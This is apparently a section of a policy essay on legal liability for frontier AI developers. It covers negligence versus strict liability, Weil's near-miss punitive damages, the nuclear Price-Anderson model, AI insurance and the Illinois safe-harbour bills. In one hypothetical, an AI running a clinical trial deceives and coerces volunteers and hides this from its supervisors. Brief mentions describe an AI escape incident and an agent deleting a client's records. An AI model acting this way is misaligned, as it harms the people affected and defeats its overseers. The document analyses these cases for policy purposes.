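California, New York and Illinois have liability lawsuits, but their frontier AI statutes set no minimum level of safety for those lawsuits to supplement.

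### Negligence or strict liability

In theory, a company that can pay for all the harm it causes will take the right precautions under either strict liability or negligence. Under strict liability, it pays for every accident it causes, so it takes any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. Under negligence, it takes the same precautions to avoid being found careless. Courts have to measure the harm under both rules, but under negligence they must also work out what a careful company would have done.

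The two rules differ when the company is short of money. These are the expected costs in the containment example, including the $50 million for the precaution where the company takes it:

| Company and rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay $10 billion, strict liability | $300 million | $250 million |
| Can pay $10 billion, negligence | $300 million | $50 million |
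| Can pay $2 billion, strict liability | $60 million | $90 million |
| Can pay $2 billion, negligence | $60 million | $50 million |

The poorer company skips the precaution under strict liability but takes it under negligence, because a careful company owes nothing under negligence even if an accident happens. This advantage of negligence depends on victims winning their cases. If they had only an even chance of proving carelessness, the company's expected cost without the precaution would fall to $30 million, and it would skip the precaution. The company would also skip it if courts made it pay only for accidents that the precaution would have prevented, because the saving would fall back to $20 million.

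Strict liability controls the amount of a dangerous activity better than negligence does. Suppose a careful company could earn $15 million by releasing another model that, even with precautions, has a 0.2% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, or an expected harm of $20 million. Under negligence, the company releases the model because it won't have to pay for that harm. Strict liability would make it pay, so it doesn't release the model, provided it could afford the damages.

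But if the public would gain $100 million from the model, strict liability has stopped a release that was worth the risk. This is the best argument that strict liability deters innovation, though it is weaker when the company can charge its customers for most of what they gain.

### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants lawsuits to be the main way of governing frontier AI. He would make developers strictly liable for the harm their models cause. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who expected tort law mostly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrived.

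Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. In an essay for Noema, Weil pointed out that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care if it gets worse. Nobody can collect damages after such a catastrophe, so Weil proposes collecting them earlier, when a model causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

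Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 of them:

- Compensation: 100 × $100,000 = $10 million
- Chance that using this system would have led to an uninsurable catastrophe: 0.2%
- Average harm from such a catastrophe: $1 trillion
- Punitive damages: 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion, or $20 million for each victim

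The proposal is meant to make developers take the larger risk into account before they release a system, because they would expect to pay for near misses.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the kind of incident Weil has in mind, and it shows how hard it is to prove the size of a risk. If jurors thought such an escape had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a $1 trillion disaster, they would add $100 million in punitive damages. At 1 in 1,000 they would add $1 billion, and no expert can confidently tell them which is right. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same guess when they decide how strict to be, and they make it before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury has a real failure to study. This is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but an official who guesses badly can revise the rule, while a company that has paid $1 billion because of a jury's bad guess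 may have no remedy except an appeal.

American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court has limited their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said few awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the victims of the drug trial could receive at most $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of what the proposal calls for. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who aren't in the lawsuit.

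Some precedent supports Weil. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on only $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and a developer that tried hard to be safe would have a much better constitutional argument against such an award. A legislature could drop the malice requirement, but it couldn't override the Supreme Court on due process.

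Developers might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe, for example by training models to avoid small, visible misbehaviour while leaving the underlying fault alone. Weil accepts this in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. The punitive damages would therefore apply only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have made the catastrophe less likely. The proposal would also give companies a stronger reason to conceal near misses, so it needs the kind of incident reporting that the state laws mostly lack.

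Weil concedes that the approach fails if catastrophes tend to arrive without warning. It also doesn't cover some indirect harms. For example, if a company publishes a model's weights and a rival that feels threatened rushes out an unsafe product, nobody could plausibly hold the first company liable for an accident caused by that product.

Weil argues that Congress should support innovation by subsidising AI research that benefits the public, instead of letting developers impose their risks on everyone else. Strict liability could also encourage safety research, since a company that must pay for every accident gains from inventing new precautions, while negligence law expects only the precautions that already exist. This is an advantage in AI because existing precautions are unreliable.

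### The nuclear industry's bargain

The United States has dealt with the risk of uninsurable accidents before. In the 1950s, power companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants because one accident could have ruined them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what they could owe and made them insure themselves up to the limit. Congress has since extended the Act to the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

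Victims can collect from the operator's cover even if a supplier caused the accident, so they don't have to work out which company was at fault. Many other countries go further and make the operator the only party that victims can sue. In the worst accidents, American operators also can't defend themselves by arguing that they were careful.

The money comes in two layers, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every large reactor in the country share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that a court can add a 5% surcharge, or about $7.9 million per reactor, if even this may not be enough. With about 95 reactors, the total is:

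$500 million + 95 × ($158 million + $7.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

Beyond that, the industry owes nothing, and Congress has to decide whether to provide further relief. The insurance isn't expensive. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025.

Kierans and colleagues think AI could follow this model, with a federal body certifying developers' safety practices and a liability cap to reward participation. Victims would be paid quickly from existing funds. Pooling could also give each developer a strong interest in whether its competitors were reckless, for example if five developers each had to contribute up to $10 billion after any one company's disaster. Nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

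The cap is the main drawback. Compensation for the Fukushima disaster in Japan has passed 10 trillion yen, several times the American pool. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics complain that the cap spares the nuclear industry the full cost of an accident. Pooling also weakens the incentive to be careful, because once damages exceed the first $500 million, the company that caused the accident contributes no more per reactor than the others do. That company does lose an expensive reactor, whereas an AI developer might still have a working model to sell.

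Weil opposes copying the Act for AI because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily powerful AI safe, and capping developers' liability would remove one of the few pressures on them to find out. Regulators do know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can prevent most of the accidents that the Act's cap would leave uncompensated.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, including nuclear weapons. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that people disagree more about its dangers, and that it is digital and hard to detect. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where a policy doesn't transfer, because we can learn from why it fails. One lesson for liability is that sharing a loss among 95 reactors works because no single owner carries too much of it,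 whereas a handful of AI developers would spread the risk much less. The same flaw might also affect several of their models at once.

The required insurance and the pool are still worth copying. Congress could adopt both without the cap and leave a developer liable for any damages above its coverage.

### What insurers will cover

Ordinary American property policies exclude nuclear accidents, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains. Insurers have started to treat some AI risks the same way. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording for much of the American industry, made available standard clauses that let insurers exclude injuries and damage caused by generative AI from general business policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI, intended for policies that cover directors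 and professional mistakes.

The exclusions are optional, so a business has to read its own policy to know whether it is covered. The bookkeeping firm whose agent deleted the joinery's records might find that the insurance it had relied on for years no longer covers such accidents.

Insurers worry most about many losses at once. In November 2025, the Financial Times quoted an executive at the insurance broker Aon as saying that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims caused by a fault in one AI provider's product. An update to a popular model reaches every customer on the same day, so a fault in it can cause losses for many of them at once, whereas a fire in one warehouse doesn't make a fire in another city more likely.

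Other insurers sell coverage for AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI product performs worse than expected, such as when a chatbot gives customers wrong answers. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits.

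Most of this insurance suits businesses that sell or use AI products, and the amounts are tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 3% of a $10 billion loss.

### Making developers buy insurance

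Weil would require developers to buy insurance coverage that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities. A company that could neither get an affordable policy nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself couldn't release the model. This would give someone more cautious than an optimistic founder a say in the release, and make the company pay for risk before any harm occurs.

Compulsory insurance could also give the $2 billion company a reason to take the precaution. If the law made the company buy cover for the other $8 billion, the precaution would lower the insurer's expected payout by $80 million and the company's own by $20 million. An insurer that noticed the precaution would pass on most of its saving through a lower premium, so the company would gain by spending the $50 million. If the insurer couldn't tell a careful company from a careless one, it would charge both the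 same, and insurance might make the company less careful.

An article from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that insurers can sometimes regulate conduct better than governments because they have better information and compete for customers. Evidence supports this where insurers know the risk well. In the 1990s, Michigan stopped subsidising the clean-up of leaking underground fuel tanks and left station owners to buy private insurance. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White compared Michigan with Illinois, which kept its subsidy, and found that Michigan's tanks leaked noticeably less after the change.

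An insurer can inspect a fuel tank and look up how often similar tanks have leaked, but it has no comparable records for a new AI model. It also pays only for losses up to its policy limit, so an insurer with $300 million at stake has little reason to fund research into a trillion-dollar disaster. If no insurer would offer enough cover at any price, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban for all but the richest developers. Supporters who think that is the right result for a model too dangerous to insure should defend it as a ban. A legislature could avoid the problem by first requiring only as much cover as insurers already sell, then raising the requirement each year.

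### Safe harbours and shields

Several proposals would instead reduce developers' liability. The economic argument for them starts from courts' mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage companies from doing things that benefit society. It may be worth having officials assess each company's risk in advance and set a standard to match. Meeting that standard should then reduce a company's penalties and sometimes rule out liability.

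SB 813, a 2025 California bill, was based on this reasoning. It would have protected developers that met standards set by outside bodies, but it did not become law. AI Frontiers warned more generally of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their products safer. A safe harbour makes that danger worse, because the paperwork can then save a company from paying damages.

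The most controversial proposal was Illinois's SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. According to the text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a weapon of mass destruction, or conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person had done it. To qualify, the developer had to:

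- not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly
- have published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model
- have published a transparency report when it released the model

The bill didn't say how safe the protocol had to make the model. A developer that had written a protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Neither route required anyone to conclude that the model was safe.

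In the containment example, a developer that carelessly saved $50 million and caused a $10 billion loss could have owed its victims nothing. The thresholds also protected qualifying developers from lawsuits over larger harms but not smaller ones. If such a developer's carelessness led its model to kill 99 people and do no other serious harm, their families could sue, but if it killed 100 they could not.

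OpenAI testified in support of the bill. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI told Wired the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law doesn't usually require proof that companies doing highly dangerous things acted intentionally or recklessly.

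By May OpenAI had changed its position. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate, in testimony that Transformer obtained, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said the company had never endorsed that provision and had only stayed silent on it. That claim is hard to accept, because protection from liability was the bill's main purpose and its sponsor had described the bill as an OpenAI initiative. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to BillTrack50 (2026), and has not become law.

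Illinois passed SB 315 instead, with the support of both companies. Davis Wright Tremaine describes one of its provisions as a safe harbour. That provision lets a developer comply with SB 315 by meeting an equivalent federal standard, which must include audits at least as rigorous as the state's, but it doesn't protect anyone from a claim for damages.

Price-Anderson limits what nuclear operators owe, but it guarantees victims a fund of more than $16 billion and applies only to plants that a regulator has licensed. The Illinois bill, SB 3444, included neither a guaranteed fund for victims nor a licensing requirement. A safe harbour would be easier to defend if an independent body had to approve the model's actual safeguards, the developer carried enough insurance to pay victims, and the protection ended if the developer ignored a danger it knew about.

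Such a scheme needs verifiers who can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill in 2026 for a voluntary pilot programme in which independent organisations would assess AI systems. Starting with a pilot is sensible because a state can find out whether the assessments are any good before using them to determine who can sue.
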